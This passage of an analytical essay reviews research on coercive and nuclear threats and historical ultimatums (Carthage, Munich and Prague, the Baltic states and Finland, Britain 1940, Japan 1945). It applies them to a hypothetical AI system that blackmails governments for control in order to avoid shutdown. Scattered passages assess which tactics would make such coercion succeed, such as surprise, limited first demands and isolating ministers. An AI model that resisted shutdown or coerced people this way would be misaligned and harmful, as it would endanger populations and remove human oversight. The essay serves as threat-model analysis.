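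Other researchers dispute the finding. Matthew Kroenig reports on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that states with a nuclear advantage have been more likely to win international crises. He uses the International Crisis Behavior dataset, but Sechser and Fuhrmann object in *Standoffs* that about 85% of its crises contain no coercive threat. For instance, the dataset lists the 1964 hostage crisis in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although the United States never threatened the Soviet Union and the Soviets conceded nothing.

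But Sechser and Fuhrmann's result does not prove that nuclear weapons are useless for coercion. Another contributor to Duck of Minerva agrees that bargaining models predict no link between military strength and the success of threats, but argues that they overlook what this implies for their nuclear finding. If nuclear states ask for more, their weapons could help them win larger concessions without raising their success rate. Beardsley adds that states which struggle to coerce others may be the ones most likely to build nuclear weapons.

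Downes and Glaser argue in *Compelling with the Bomb?* that both camps have mostly counted cases in which a state possessed nuclear weapons, when they should have counted threats to use them. They include only demands for change backed by an explicit or tacit nuclear threat, and find just ten since 1945. Three plausibly succeeded (30%): the American threat against Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats against China in 1969. With so few cases, reclassifying one outcome would change the success rate by ten percentage points.

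Their explanation matters more for an AI coercer than the rate. In most nuclear crises, both sides know about the weapons beforehand, and a state that expects to lose can back out early. Those that remain tend to be well matched in strength and determination, so the outcome depends on what each learns about the other during the crisis. When the nuclear threat comes as a surprise, the target has not taken the weapons into account, so the threatening state's much greater ability to do harm should make the target more likely to concede.

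An AI system's ultimatum would probably be a surprise of this kind. Governments would have connected the system to their power grids because it was useful, without considering whether they could survive a confrontation with it. If Downes and Glaser are right, the damage the system could do might matter more than the averages in Sechser's data suggest.

In their reply to reviewers in Trager and colleagues, Sechser and Fuhrmann say nuclear blackmail would be more likely to succeed if the coercer had few other military options, had something of the highest importance at stake, and expected little backlash. An AI system trying to avoid being shut down could meet all three conditions. It would have no army, it might see its continued existence as at risk, and it might care little about the disapproval of other governments.

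### What counts as success

Success rates vary partly because researchers define success differently. Haun applied three definitions to the same 77 cases. The great power achieved its main aims, by whatever means, in 71% of them. The rate falls to 56% if cases in which it had to turn from coercion to brute force don't count as successes, and to 43% if cases in which the target gave in only after the coercer had used more than token force don't count either.

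Sechser and Fuhrmann count one of the 210 threats as successful only if the target complied without the coercer having to use force, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their book. Their figures imply an overall success rate of about 29%, compared with 41.4% in Sechser's original article. The book chapter *How Coercive Diplomacy Works* (2025) gives a historical success rate of 35% for compellence, and Pauly says that strong states prevail about a third of the time.

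The definition behind Haun's 56% suits the AI case best, although the figure covers demands of every size. The strictest definitions would count it as a failure for the AI system if a government held out for four days without water and then handed over the passwords, even though the government would have lost control permanently.

None of these definitions depends on whether the target was safer after it complied. In his dissertation, Haun codes the American demand that Iraq give up its weapons of mass destruction as a success, because Saddam Hussein chose to abide by the United Nations resolution. Haun's later book lists the 2003 Iraq War as a failure of coercion, because the United States abandoned coercion for war. Whichever coding is better, the United States carried out its threat to invade even though Iraq had complied.

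### Threats that are missing from the data

Researchers can only count threats that coercers chose to make, which produces a selection effect. Suppose 100 governments could each face a demand that threatened their survival, and 90 would refuse. A coercer that judged its targets well might threaten only 12, including all ten that would yield. The data would then show a success rate of 83%, even though 90% of the governments would have refused.

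Bias in the data can also make threats look less effective than they are. A weak state that expects to lose may concede before anyone threatens it, so some of the easiest victories are never recorded. Other coercers make threats that they hope will be refused. In the last days before the January 1991 deadline for Iraq to leave Kuwait, Haun writes, the White House feared that its threat might succeed, because Saddam Hussein would then have kept his army. On the eve of the ground war in February, Saddam accepted a Soviet plan that gave him 21 days to withdraw. President Bush insisted on 48 hours, which would have forced Iraq to leave behind heavy weapons and prepared defences, and Saddam refused.

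Haun's dissertation codes that ultimatum as a failed demand that threatened Iraq's survival. The case is weak evidence of how a target would respond to a coercer that sincerely wanted it to comply. An AI system that needed the passwords would have good reason to make compliance easy and to start with the government it thought most likely to give in. The average response of all governments would then be a poor predictor of whether the AI would succeed.

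The datasets also contain no direct measure of how much a target valued what it stood to lose. Sechser records the type of issue, and Haun judges what a concession would have done to the state. Inferring high stakes from a refusal would make the claim that states refuse when the stakes are high true by definition. Haun's codings do not simply follow the outcomes. He codes Germany's demands on Poland in 1939 as no threat to the state's survival, although Poland fought, and the demand that Serbia give up Kosovo as a threat to survival, although Serbia conceded. Such judgements are debatable. In the Polish case, Germany had annexed what remained of Czechoslovakia earlier that year, and Poles could reasonably have feared that a limited demand would lead to the same end.

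Sechser excludes threats between states already at war, because he thinks they probably work differently from peacetime threats. An AI system that had begun cutting off cities might have more in common with a wartime enemy than with most of the coercers he studied. He also excludes faits accomplis, so a dataset built on his rules would omit a system that seized control first and then told governments to accept it. If states often tolerate such seizures, a count of demands alone would overstate how well they protect what they value.

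Even with these gaps, the evidence somewhat supports the view that demands threatening a state's survival fail more often than others when the state can resist. But states have accepted such demands too often for anyone to assume that a government would refuse. It is unclear how to classify a government facing an AI system, because Haun judged a state's ability to resist by its military means. A country with a powerful army but no way to run its water supply without the AI might count as able to resist by that standard, yet be unable to hold out for a week.

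## States ordered to give up their independence: Carthage, Czechoslovakia, Finland and the Baltic states

Haun had to judge from the outside whether each state could resist. Accounts of individual crises sometimes show whether the leaders themselves thought they could, and what they expected the coercer to want next. Carthage in 149 BC, Czechoslovakia in 1938 and 1939, and Finland and the Baltic states in 1939 all faced a much stronger power but responded differently. These cases were chosen for their contrast, so they may help explain why responses differ, but they cannot show how often states refuse. Someone who instead chose Belgium in 1914 and Greece in 1940, which both rejected an ultimatum and fought, might conclude that nearly every state refuses.

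### Carthage: weapons first, then the city

Carthage, a trading city near modern Tunis, had lost two long wars to Rome. After the second, it gave up its fleet and war elephants, paid tribute, and promised not to wage war without Rome's permission. Massinissa, the king of neighbouring Numidia and an ally of Rome, kept taking Carthaginian land, and eventually Carthage sent an army against him. According to Appian's *The Punic Wars*, only a few of the army's 58,000 men got home.

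Carthage tried to placate Rome by condemning its generals to death, and asked what else it had to do. The Senate replied that the Carthaginians knew perfectly well. The senators had already decided on war, and when the nearby port of Utica went over to Rome, they sent more than 80,000 soldiers to Africa with secret orders not to stop until they had razed Carthage. Rome gained a great deal by refusing to say how much it wanted, although Schelling thought that a party that compels has to say so.

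The same messenger told Carthage that Rome had declared war and that its fleet had sailed. The Carthaginians thought they would lose because, as Appian describes it, they had no ships, allies or hired soldiers, and no stores for a siege. Their envoys went to Rome and surrendered unconditionally. Polybius, in *The Third Punic War, 149-146 BCE*, explains that people who surrendered to Rome in this form gave up everything they owned, including their land, cities, harbours, temples and tombs. The Senate then appeared to hand most of it back. It promised Carthage its freedom, laws and territory, on condition that it sent 300 children of leading families as hostages within thirty days and obeyed whatever the consuls commanding the expedition ordered next.

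The Carthaginians saw the gaps in this promise. Appian writes that they were suspicious because Rome did not guarantee the hostages' return, and Polybius writes that the answer alarmed them because it did not mention the city. In Polybius's account, a speaker named Mago told his fellow citizens that they should have asked about the city before they surrendered. They now had to either obey every order they could bear or face an invasion. They sent the hostages. One of the consuls had summoned Polybius from Greece to help, but he heard about the hostages on the way, assumed that the war was over and sailed home.

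The consuls then crossed to Africa and asked for every weapon in the city. The envoys objected that Carthage needed to defend itself against Hasdrubal, a general it had condemned, who was camped nearby with 20,000 men. The consul Censorinus said he would deal with Hasdrubal. He announced the last order only after Carthage had handed over 2,000 catapults and armour for 200,000 men. The people had to leave, settle at least ten miles from the sea and let Rome demolish the city.

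An envoy named Banno asked how Rome could destroy a city that it had promised to leave free. In Appian's version, Censorinus answered, "We consider you to be Carthage, not the ground and buildings where you live." He argued that Rome had kept its word, since the Carthaginians would have their own laws wherever they went. Appian wrote about three centuries later and may have composed the speeches himself, as Polybius thought historians commonly did. But Polybius reports that Greeks argued afterwards about whether Rome had cheated, and some thought it had not, because Carthage had given up any right to object before it heard the order. An AI system that promised to keep a country's people safe could leave itself similar room to interpret that promise.

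The envoys seem to have wanted to comply. Appian says they asked Censorinus to bring his fleet up to the city to frighten their own people into accepting the order, but the people still refused. He describes crowds tearing apart senators who had advised giving up the hostages. The same day, the Carthaginian senate declared war, freed the slaves, and begged Hasdrubal, who by then had 30,000 men, to overlook his death sentence and take command outside the walls. People turned temples into workshops, where they made 100 shields, 300 swords and 1,000 catapult missiles a day, and women cut off their hair for catapult strings. The consuls were slow to attack, partly because they thought they could take an unarmed city whenever they liked, and partly because they expected the Carthaginians to lose heart once they had time to reflect.

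Carthage held out for nearly three years. Late in the siege the Roman commander, Scipio, offered Hasdrubal, the Carthaginian commander, safety for himself, his family and ten other families, but Hasdrubal refused. Polybius despised Hasdrubal and says he gave banquets while his people starved, but admits some admiration for his refusal. In 146 BC Rome took the city, destroyed it and enslaved the 50,000 survivors.

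Carthage decided to fight only after it had given up most of its means of resisting. This conflicts with the simple inequality, under which a target should be more willing to yield as its chances get worse. The most likely explanation is that Carthage also had less to gain by complying. The Carthaginians had just seen Rome make one promise meaningless, so they had little reason to believe the next, and Banno said that a people who lived by the sea could not survive inland. A small chance of keeping the city may have looked better than a promise from Rome. It is doubtful that they would have done better by fighting at the first demand, since they had no fleet or field army even then, but they would have started with 200,000 sets of armour.

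Carthage could also still resist. It had its craftsmen, a triple wall about fifteen metres high on the landward side, and Hasdrubal's army, which controlled much of the countryside and sent in food. Similarly, a government that had surrendered all its passwords might still have engineers who could find another way to cut power to a data centre. They would need time to do so, as Carthage did, and Carthage had that time because the consuls hesitated.

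### Czechoslovakia: the forts, then the state

Carthage had few soldiers left when Rome threatened it, but Czechoslovakia had a large modern army in September 1938, when Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland. This was the borderland where many of the country's three million Germans lived and where its main defences stood. Binar (2018), in *The Defence Sector and Its Effect on National Security*, puts these defences at about 10,000 light bunkers and 250 heavy ones, built to delay a German attack while the army mobilised. By the end of September the army had more than 1.1 million men, 350 tanks and 1,400 aircraft.

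The Czechoslovak government had been making concessions for months. The leader of the Sudeten German Party had agreed with Hitler to keep raising the party's demands until the government had to refuse, which would provide evidence of Czech oppression. In early September the government made its largest concession and accepted all the demands, even though this would have created an autonomous Nazi administration inside the country. About a week later the Sudeten Germans revolted anyway, and the government swiftly defeated them.

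The generals wanted to fight, and in a memorandum of 9 September they opposed any concession. The prime minister, Milan Hodža, responded by reminding their chief, Ludvík Krejčí, that soldiers should stay out of politics. Krejčí did not think Czechoslovakia could defeat Germany alone, so the value of its bunkers depended on other countries coming to help. He had told the Soviet ambassador in March that Germany could not destroy Czechoslovakia in one swift strike, so an attack would draw in other powers and become a European war.

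President Edvard Beneš had reason to doubt that any other country would help Czechoslovakia fight. In May 1938 his government had called up about 180,000 reservists after reports that German troops were gathering near the border. The reports were wrong, and much of the world, including Britain and France, blamed Czechoslovakia for making the crisis worse. Binar writes that Beneš had this in mind in mid-September when he ruled out the larger mobilisation his generals wanted. At the end of the month Britain and France agreed with Germany and Italy at Munich that Czechoslovakia should give up the borderland. In *Stalinova politika do Češkoslovaške v letih 1938-1939*, a study of Stalin's policy towards the country, Lukes concludes that the Soviet Union did not intend to send military help, whether or not France did. Beneš gave up a fifth of the country without a fight, a decision The New York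 Review of Books describes as a "choiceless choice".

Germany demanded territory, and the Czechoslovak government could tell itself that the state would survive without it. But the land contained the country's bunkers, so giving it up weakened Czechoslovakia's defences, much as giving up the riverbank does in Fearon's model. On 21 October, Hitler ordered his armed forces to be ready to "smash" the rest of Czechoslovakia at any time if its policy became hostile, according to the Nuremberg judgment, reproduced on the French history site PHDN.

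Beneš's successor was Emil Hácha, an elderly judge with little experience of politics. On 14 March 1939 Slovakia declared its independence, and Hácha travelled to Berlin to ask Hitler to spare what remained. Their meeting began at 1.15 in the morning. *Record of a meeting between Hitler and Czech president Hacha* contains minutes taken by a German diplomat, Hewel. In them, Hitler says that the German army will invade at six o'clock and that nothing can stop it. Hácha can decide only whether the Czechs will resist. If they do, Hitler says, Germany will destroy their army in two days and grant them nothing, but if they let the Germans in, they will have autonomy and a national life of their own.

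Hácha asked whether Hitler only wanted to disarm the Czech army, which might be done some other way. Hitler said his decision was irrevocable. According to the minutes, Hácha had already called resistance foolish and asked how he was supposed to hold back a whole nation within four hours. He thought that people would understand his decision in a few years, and that in fifty they would probably think it fortunate.

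Hácha then had further talks with Hitler's representatives. At some point that night Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, threatened to bomb Prague, as he later admitted at Nuremberg. It is unclear how much the threat affected the outcome. In Radio Prague International's *March 15, 1939*, Hácha first refuses to sign and gives way after Göring makes the threat. Göring gave a different account to the British ambassador, who reported it to London (Henderson, 1939, *British Blue Book*). In Göring's version, Hácha was willing to sign from the start but needed his government's consent. He telephoned Prague and the ministers agreed, but they could not guarantee that every battalion would hold its fire. Göring claimed that he mentioned bombing only after this.

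Göring had an obvious interest in making the surrender look voluntary, and Hewel was not a neutral witness. But in both accounts Hácha was ready to give up before he heard about the bombers, and the invasion alone might have been enough to persuade him. This matters because the threat to destroy a capital city is the part of the story most like an AI's threat to cut off a city's water.

Hitler had also made sure that Hácha would almost certainly lose his country's independence even if he refused. In the inequality, s (the chance of losing control even after refusing) was close to 1, so complying made sense if it lowered the chance of punishment even slightly. Hácha told Hitler that he had once wondered whether independence was good for the country at all, though he may have said this only because he was begging for leniency.

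In the agreement, Hácha placed the fate of his people in Hitler's hands, and Hitler promised them "the autonomous development of their national life" (the text is in Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project). Hácha stayed on as president of a German protectorate. In 1942 the Germans shot Alois Eliáš, Hácha's former prime minister, who had kept in touch with the Czechoslovak government in exile. Czechoslovakia recovered its independence in 1945 because other states had defeated Germany.

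### One coercer and four neighbours

In autumn 1939 the Soviet Union made related demands of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Finland within about two weeks. These cases can be compared more closely than Carthage and Prague can, because the same state made the demands at nearly the same time. Germany, the only other great power in the region, had secretly agreed to leave all four countries to Stalin.

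The Soviet Union began with Estonia. On 24 September its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told his Estonian counterpart, Karl Selter, that the Soviet Union needed an outlet to the Baltic Sea, and asked him not to compel the Soviet Union to use force. Selter and another delegate, Ants Piip, recorded the talks, and their record appeared in English as *Minutes of the Soviet-Estonian Negotiations for the Mutual Assistance Pact of 1939* (1968). Parming writes in *Negotiating in the Kremlin* that Soviet agents abducted Piip in 1940 and that he probably died in Siberia.

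Newspapers in Papers Past, the National Library of New Zealand's collection, reported Soviet aircraft over Tallinn, the Estonian capital, and Soviet warships in battle formation off the coast. On 27 September, *General Anxiety Mounts in Estonia* quoted a broadcast by General Johan Laidoner, the commander of the Estonian army, who said Estonia would defend itself "valiantly and unitedly" if attacked. Estonia signed the next day.

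The treaty allowed the Soviet Union to station troops at bases in Estonia for ten years. Under its terms, the land remained Estonian and each side promised to respect the other's sovereignty. Latvia signed a similar treaty on 5 October and Lithuania on 10 October. Lithuania accepted about 20,000 Soviet soldiers and received in return part of the Vilnius region, which had belonged to Poland, so in its case Stalin combined the threat with a large inducement.

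Estonian leaders had reasons to distrust these assurances. Selter recalled in *Testimony of Estonia's Foreign Minister Karl Selter* that in December 1924 some 500 agents from Russia and about 1,000 local sympathisers had tried to overthrow the Estonian government by force. Two days after Estonia signed the treaty, the Soviet defence commissar and chief of staff ordered their commanders to seek quarters in more places than it named. From 18 October Soviet troops marched across Estonia in two columns without incident, according to an editor's note on a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Laurence Steinhardt. They soon outnumbered the Estonian armed forces.

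In June 1940 the Soviet Union demanded that the Baltic states install new governments and admit more Soviet troops. Lithuania received its ultimatum on 14 June. Estonia received one two days later and had until midnight that day to respond. Its ministers resigned, as the ultimatum required, and Soviet forces occupied the country. They also occupied Latvia after a similar ultimatum. The new authorities held rigged elections, and by August the Soviet Union had annexed all three states.

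Moscow invited Finland to talks on 5 October 1939. According to Sechser, Stalin asked at various points for a naval base at Hanko, a revised border on the Karelian Isthmus near Leningrad, anchorage in Finnish ports and several islands. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a German attack. He believed he could easily beat the Finns but preferred to avoid a war that might distract him or bring in Britain, France or the United States.

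The Finns made counteroffers, Stalin moderated some of his demands, and Finnish leaders debated at length how much territory it was worth giving up to reduce the risk of war. Soviet negotiators tried to find the Finns' limit by pointing to an island on a map and asking whether they would give it up. The Finns recognised the tactic and refused to cooperate. The talks failed after weeks of negotiation.

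The Soviet Union attacked on 30 November. The Finns fought for more than three months and then asked for peace. Perhaps 127,000 died on the Soviet side. Finland gave up more land than Stalin had originally demanded, but it kept its government and army.

### Why some refused

The obvious explanations for these answers each fit some of the cases and fail in others.

| Decision | Means of resisting | Hope of outside help | Answer |
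|---|---|---|---|
| Carthage, on its weapons | 200,000 sets of armour, strong walls, no fleet | None | Yielded |
| Carthage, on leaving the city | Strong walls, 30,000 men outside, improvised weapons | None | Fought |
| Czechoslovakia, 1938 | 1.1 million men and a fortified border | Lost at Munich | Yielded |
| Czechoslovakia, 1939 | An army without its forts | None | Yielded |
| Baltic states, 1939 | Small armies, open country | Little | Yielded |
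| Finland, 1939 | A larger country of forest and lakes | Uncertain | Refused and fought |

Terrain and military strength seem to distinguish Finland from the Baltic states. Forests, lakes and a hard winter slowed the Soviet advance into Finland, whereas the Baltic states were smaller and flatter, and Haun judged them unable to resist at all. But strength alone does not explain the other two cases. Czechoslovakia yielded in 1938 with a stronger army than Finland ever had, and Carthage fought after giving up its weapons. Finland's strength was also not obvious to everyone beforehand, since Stalin badly underestimated its army despite having every reason to study it.

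The loss of expected help better explains why Czechoslovakia yielded. Its whole defence depended on holding out until other powers joined in, and once Britain and France had backed the demand, its army could not expect to win. Stalin's own worry about Western intervention suggests that Finland's hope for it was reasonable, though no foreign army came. Carthage fought even though it expected no help.

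Finland probably did not refuse because it understood Stalin better than the Baltic states did. It turned him down eight months before he annexed them, so it could not have learned from their experience. All four governments had, however, seen Hitler take Prague six months after Munich, and Estonia also remembered the Soviet-backed coup attempt of 1924. They may have distrusted Stalin about equally but disagreed about what they could do. The Finns may also have doubted that he would attack. Sechser concludes that each side overestimated the strength of its position, which would mean that the Finnish refusal came partly from optimism. If so, it is poor evidence of how a government would answer an AI system that had already blacked out a city to show that its threats were real.

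Stalin's demands also differed. He asked the Baltic states to admit his soldiers, under treaties that kept their borders and governments in place, and he asked Finland to give up land for good, including part of the route an invading army would take. The Baltic concession looked less permanent but proved more dangerous, because it put a foreign army inside each country before the next demand arrived. Still, Finland might have kept its independence had it agreed, and the Baltic states might have fought and lost theirs in 1939 instead of 1940, with many more dead.

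These cases fit the idea that leaders compare what they might save by resisting with what they expect to keep by complying. Beneš thought he could keep a smaller state by yielding and would lose a war if he refused. The Baltic governments still had their sovereignty on paper. Hácha had no state left to save, but he could hope to save lives and some autonomy. The Finns had a fair chance of inflicting heavy losses on an invader, and the crowd at Carthage no longer believed that obedience would leave it anything. But the idea is easy to fit to decisions whose outcome is already known. If Hácha had ordered the army to fight, one could have explained that too, by saying that he had learned from Munich as the Carthaginians had learned from Rome.

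### Who decided, and what they knew

The number of people involved may have mattered too. Hácha decided in the middle of the night in Hitler's chancellery, with one minister beside him and a telephone line to Prague. The Carthaginian envoys, in a similar position, wanted to submit, but an angry city overruled them. Estonia's government, however, agreed even though Selter was able to go home and consult first. An AI system that controlled communications could isolate ministers much as Hitler isolated Hácha, leaving them with a few hours to decide and no reliable way to find out whether other governments had yielded.

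None of these coercers opened by demanding the end of independence. Rome concealed its final orders until Carthage had handed over its weapons, Hitler took Czechoslovakia's forts six months before he took the state, and Stalin had troops in the Baltic countries before he replaced their governments. By the time they faced the final demand, the targets had lost much of their ability to refuse it. In the 72-hour ultimatum, the AI system would instead demand everything while the government could still shut it down. No state in these cases had to answer such a demand at full strength. The cases suggest that a patient coercer would avoid making it and would begin with a demand that seemed limited, as those for hostages and bases did.

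Ministers would also have more reason to refuse an AI system that needed their government's passwords than Hácha had to refuse Hitler. Hitler could occupy Prague whether or not Hácha signed, and wanted his signature to make the occupation easier. The AI system could not simply take the passwords, so a minister who refused would have a real chance of keeping control. If the system convinced ministers that refusal was futile, truthfully or not, they would believe they faced the same choice as Hácha.

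## Fighting on or accepting terms: Britain in 1940 and Japan in 1945

Hácha gave way because he believed that refusing could no longer save his country. In May 1940, British ministers argued for three days about whether refusing terms could still save Britain, and decided that it could. Japan's leaders faced a similar question in August 1945 and surrendered. Detailed records of both debates show how leaders weighed a punishment against something they could not bear to lose.

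### What Halifax and Churchill disagreed about

By 26 May 1940 the German army had broken through France and trapped most of Britain's army around Dunkirk. Churchill had been prime minister for 16 days. His War Cabinet had four other members: Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary; Neville Chamberlain, the previous prime minister; and Clement Attlee and Arthur Greenwood of the Labour Party. The War Cabinet met nine times in three days. The Museum of the Prime Minister's *The Cabinet Crisis, May 1940* contains long extracts from the confidential minutes.

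Halifax wanted to find out what Britain would have to concede for peace. Italy was still neutral, and he thought Mussolini might mediate to keep Hitler from dominating Europe. According to Diplomat Magazine, ministers discussed what Italy would probably ask for in return, including the neutralisation of Gibraltar and the Suez Canal and the demilitarisation of Malta. Halifax would have refused any terms that threatened Britain's independence. But if independence was safe, he did not want to stake the country's future on whether German bombs hit its aircraft factories. He also thought Britain might get better terms before France collapsed than three months later. In its commentary on the minutes, the National Archives rejects the common view that he was a defeatist.

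Churchill was also willing to give up territory. He told Halifax on 26 May that he would be thankful to escape on terms that left Britain "the essentials and the elements of our vital strength", but he did not believe that Hitler would offer them. He argued that any settlement would stop Britain from rearming and so "put us completely at his mercy". He told the ministers outside the War Cabinet that Germany would demand the fleet and call this disarmament, and that Britain would become a "slave state" under someone like Oswald Mosley, the leader of the British fascists.

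Both men therefore valued much the same thing, Britain's independence, but disagreed about whether it would survive a settlement. Halifax thought it might, while Churchill thought Britain would lose it entirely, either at once or soon after. Churchill's reasoning resembles Fearon's about the riverbank, with the fleet and the aircraft factories in place of the river.

Churchill also thought that Britain could reverse a decision to fight but not a decision to settle. If the war went badly, Britain could ask for terms later, and he expected them to be no worse than those available in May. If it settled, it would be disarmed and could not go back to fighting. The same is true of the 72-hour ultimatum. A government that refuses can still hand over its passwords on the fourth day, although people may have died by then. This is a good reason to refuse at first, unless the first days of the shutdown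 would do most of the damage.

Halifax and Chamberlain saw little harm in asking about terms, but others thought that asking would itself be harmful. Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, said that any sign of weakness would encourage Germany and Italy and damage morale at home, and Greenwood predicted terrible consequences if the public learned that Britain had offered territory for peace. Churchill put the chance of decent terms at a thousand to one against. At those odds an inquiry was worth making only if it did almost no harm, but Halifax had the better case if the chance was more like one in ten.

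The ministers also had some hope of success. Churchill thought Britain's prestige would recover if it was still unbeaten after two or three months, and that its position would be entirely different once a German invasion had failed. British intelligence believed Germany had to win by the end of the year, before fuel shortages and the blockade became intolerable. Chamberlain called fighting on "a considerable gamble", and the War Cabinet agreed. Nobody yet knew how much of the army would get home. The evacuation had begun only on the evening of 26 May and eventually rescued 338,226 Allied soldiers.

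Some of these beliefs were wrong. Germany was not short of time, and its fuel shortages became serious only in 1944. Ministers also feared that bombers would quickly destroy Britain's cities and industry, which the German air force was not equipped to do. They chose to fight even though they expected worse bombing than they got, which suggests resolve, but they also expected Germany to weaken much sooner than it did. France, which had no sea between it and Germany, signed an armistice on 22 June, eight days after the Germans took Paris.

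Churchill settled the argument on 28 May by going outside the War Cabinet. He adjourned it, told about 25 other ministers that he meant to fight, and returned to report their enthusiastic response. He later wrote that they would have thrown him out of office if he had faltered. Even then, in a telegram to the French prime minister that night, he rejected an approach to Mussolini "at this moment" but did not rule out a later one.

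### What Japan's leaders still hoped for

By the summer of 1945, Japan had suffered far more than Britain had when it decided to fight on in 1940. American bombers had attacked 66 urban areas and destroyed about 40% of the country's urban infrastructure. The average person ate about 1,640 calories a day, down from 2,000 in 1941 (Frank, *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*). Mines and submarines had stopped almost all food imports, and the rice harvest was heading for 6.4 million tonnes, compared with 10 million in 1942. About half the population lived in areas that could not feed themselves. The Americans called their mining campaign Operation Starvation. They also dropped leaflets that warned of famine and encouraged people to surrender in return for food (Farina, 2025, *Feeding hope, starving resistance*).

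In June 1945, Japan's leaders met before Emperor Hirohito with staff papers forecasting a food shortage that would threaten the lives of much of the population. They nevertheless approved a plan, Ketsu Go, to inflict such heavy losses on an American invasion that the United States would negotiate.

This hope was more reasonable than it may sound. By August, Japan had assembled 14 divisions and several thousand aircraft to defend the southern island of Kyushu, where the Americans did plan to land. The American plan had assumed that the invaders would outnumber the defenders three to one. At the end of July, General MacArthur's intelligence chief warned that the ratio might fall to one to one, "which is not the recipe for victory". The American naval commander in the Pacific had privately withdrawn his support for an invasion in May. But Ketsu Go would work only if the Americans invaded, and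 Frank points out that if they did not, Japan's military leaders had nothing to offer except national suicide.

Japan also hoped that the Soviet Union, which was still neutral, would mediate. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) collects the cables between the foreign minister, Togo Shigenori, and his ambassador in Moscow, Sato Naotake. Sato thought mediation was hopeless and advised accepting unconditional surrender if the Allies would preserve the Imperial House. Togo rejected this. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's forces and threatened "prompt and utter destruction". Stalin had not signed it, so Togo asked Sato to find out what the Soviets thought.

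Japan's leaders most wanted to save the *kokutai*, the national polity centred on the emperor. Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues that they were prepared to sacrifice millions more Japanese lives for it, although they disagreed about what it was. They were more flexible about other things. On 8 August, army planners studied what to do if the Soviet Union demanded that Japan withdraw completely from mainland Asia. The army preferred to give up all that territory to keep the Soviets neutral, or even to bring them in on Japan's side.

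### From Hiroshima to the surrender

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August killed at least 70,000 people immediately. The army would not accept that the weapon was atomic until it had investigated, and the navy's chief of staff argued that the Americans could not have many. The Supreme War Council, whose six members all had to agree on any decision, did not meet for three days. On 7 August, Togo sent Sato another urgent cable asking for the Soviet answer.

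That answer was a declaration of war, and the news reached Tokyo early on 9 August. The council met that morning. Togo wanted to accept the Potsdam Declaration on one condition, that the imperial institution survive. The army minister, Anami Korechika, and the two chiefs of staff wanted three more: that Japan disarm its own forces, that it try its own war criminals, and that there be no occupation. During the meeting they learned that the United States had dropped a second atomic bomb, on Nagasaki. Anami told the full cabinet that afternoon that the Americans might have 100 such bombs and that Tokyo could be next, but he still opposed Togo's proposal.

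Late that night the prime minister, Suzuki Kantaro, asked the emperor to break the deadlock, and Hirohito chose the single condition. At the urging of the nationalist Hiranuma Kiichiro, however, Japan broadened its wording, asking the Allies to make no demand that "prejudices the prerogatives of His Majesty as a Sovereign Ruler". Frank argues that this would have let the emperor veto an occupying army's reforms.

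The US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, neither accepted nor rejected the condition, but replied that the emperor would be subject to the Allied commander. His reply was ambiguous enough for Japanese readers to believe they could decide the emperor's future role themselves. The chiefs of staff told Hirohito that accepting would turn Japan into a "slave nation", almost the words Churchill had used in 1940. Suzuki thought the reply gave "dim hope in the dark" of preserving the emperor. The cabinet was still split on 13 August. The next day Hirohito told his ministers to accept, because further fighting would reduce the nation to ashes. Army officers seized the palace that night to stop the surrender, but Anami did not support them, and they failed.

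### Which event was decisive

The Japanese historian Asada Sadao argues that the atomic bombs contributed most to Japan's surrender because they struck the country itself and came as a surprise, whereas the army had expected a Soviet attack at some point. Frank also gives the bombs more weight and calls the Soviet intervention significant but not decisive.

Hasegawa thinks that the Soviet attack influenced Japan's leaders more than the Hiroshima bomb did, though neither was decisive, and that the Nagasaki bomb made no difference. His best evidence is that the leaders waited for an answer from Moscow after Hiroshima but met within hours of the Soviet attack. He also compares two entries in the diary of Kawabe Torashiro, the army's deputy chief of staff. On 7 August, Kawabe wrote that reports from Hiroshima had seriously disturbed him. On 9 August he began, "The Soviets have finally risen!",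 and admitted that his judgement had been wrong. Hasegawa believes that the Soviet attack alone might have produced a surrender before November, but that the bombs alone would not have.

Frank explains the delay after Hiroshima differently. The Japanese military had worked on its own atomic bomb and knew how hard the material for one was to make, so its leaders had good reason to doubt that the Americans had many. Nagasaki removed that doubt for Anami. Frank also shows that Tokyo did not know how large the Soviet attack was. Commanders in Manchuria reported three infantry divisions when there were at least fifteen. The army's chief of staff said that night that the Soviet entry was unfavourable but did not invalidate the plan to defend the homeland.

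Frank also stresses fear of revolution at home. On 12 August the navy minister, Yonai Mitsumasa, called the bombs and the Soviet entry into the war "gifts from the gods", because they let the government surrender without admitting that domestic conditions had forced it to. Herbert Bix thinks Hirohito mainly wanted to stay on the throne and keep real political power. Barton Bernstein and Martin Sherwin argue that Hiroshima and the Soviet declaration of war would together have been enough to make Japan surrender without the bombing of Nagasaki.

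Historians also disagree about whether a clearer assurance would have ended the war sooner. Hasegawa thinks the war might have ended sooner if the Potsdam Declaration had promised a constitutional monarchy and Stalin had signed it. Frank replies that Togo had already rejected Sato's suggestion of surrendering on almost those terms. Togo may have been unable to say anything softer in an official cable, so his rejection does not prove that the promise would have failed.

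The evidence cannot settle all of this. The bombs and the Soviet attack came within four days of each other, and many accounts date from after the war, when witnesses had reputations to protect. Hasegawa suspects that Kido Koichi, the emperor's closest adviser, exaggerated Hirohito's wish for peace. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) relied mainly on interviews in its investigation of the surrender, and it could not question Togo, who was awaiting trial, or Anami, who had killed himself.

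### Losing hope and keeping something

These accounts are more compatible than the dispute over shocks suggests, because each event removed a different reason to keep fighting. The Soviet attack ended the hope of mediation. The atomic bombs threatened Ketsu Go because the United States might no longer need to invade. Hasegawa acknowledges that Suzuki told the cabinet on 13 August that the bombs had nullified the traditional defence of the homeland. By then the leaders had much less reason to think resistance would protect the throne, and Byrnes's reply gave them some reason to think surrender might.

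The ruined cities and the hunger had not been enough by themselves to make Japan's leaders accept terms. The leaders most valued the throne, and the suffering mattered to them largely because they came to fear that a desperate population might overthrow the emperor.

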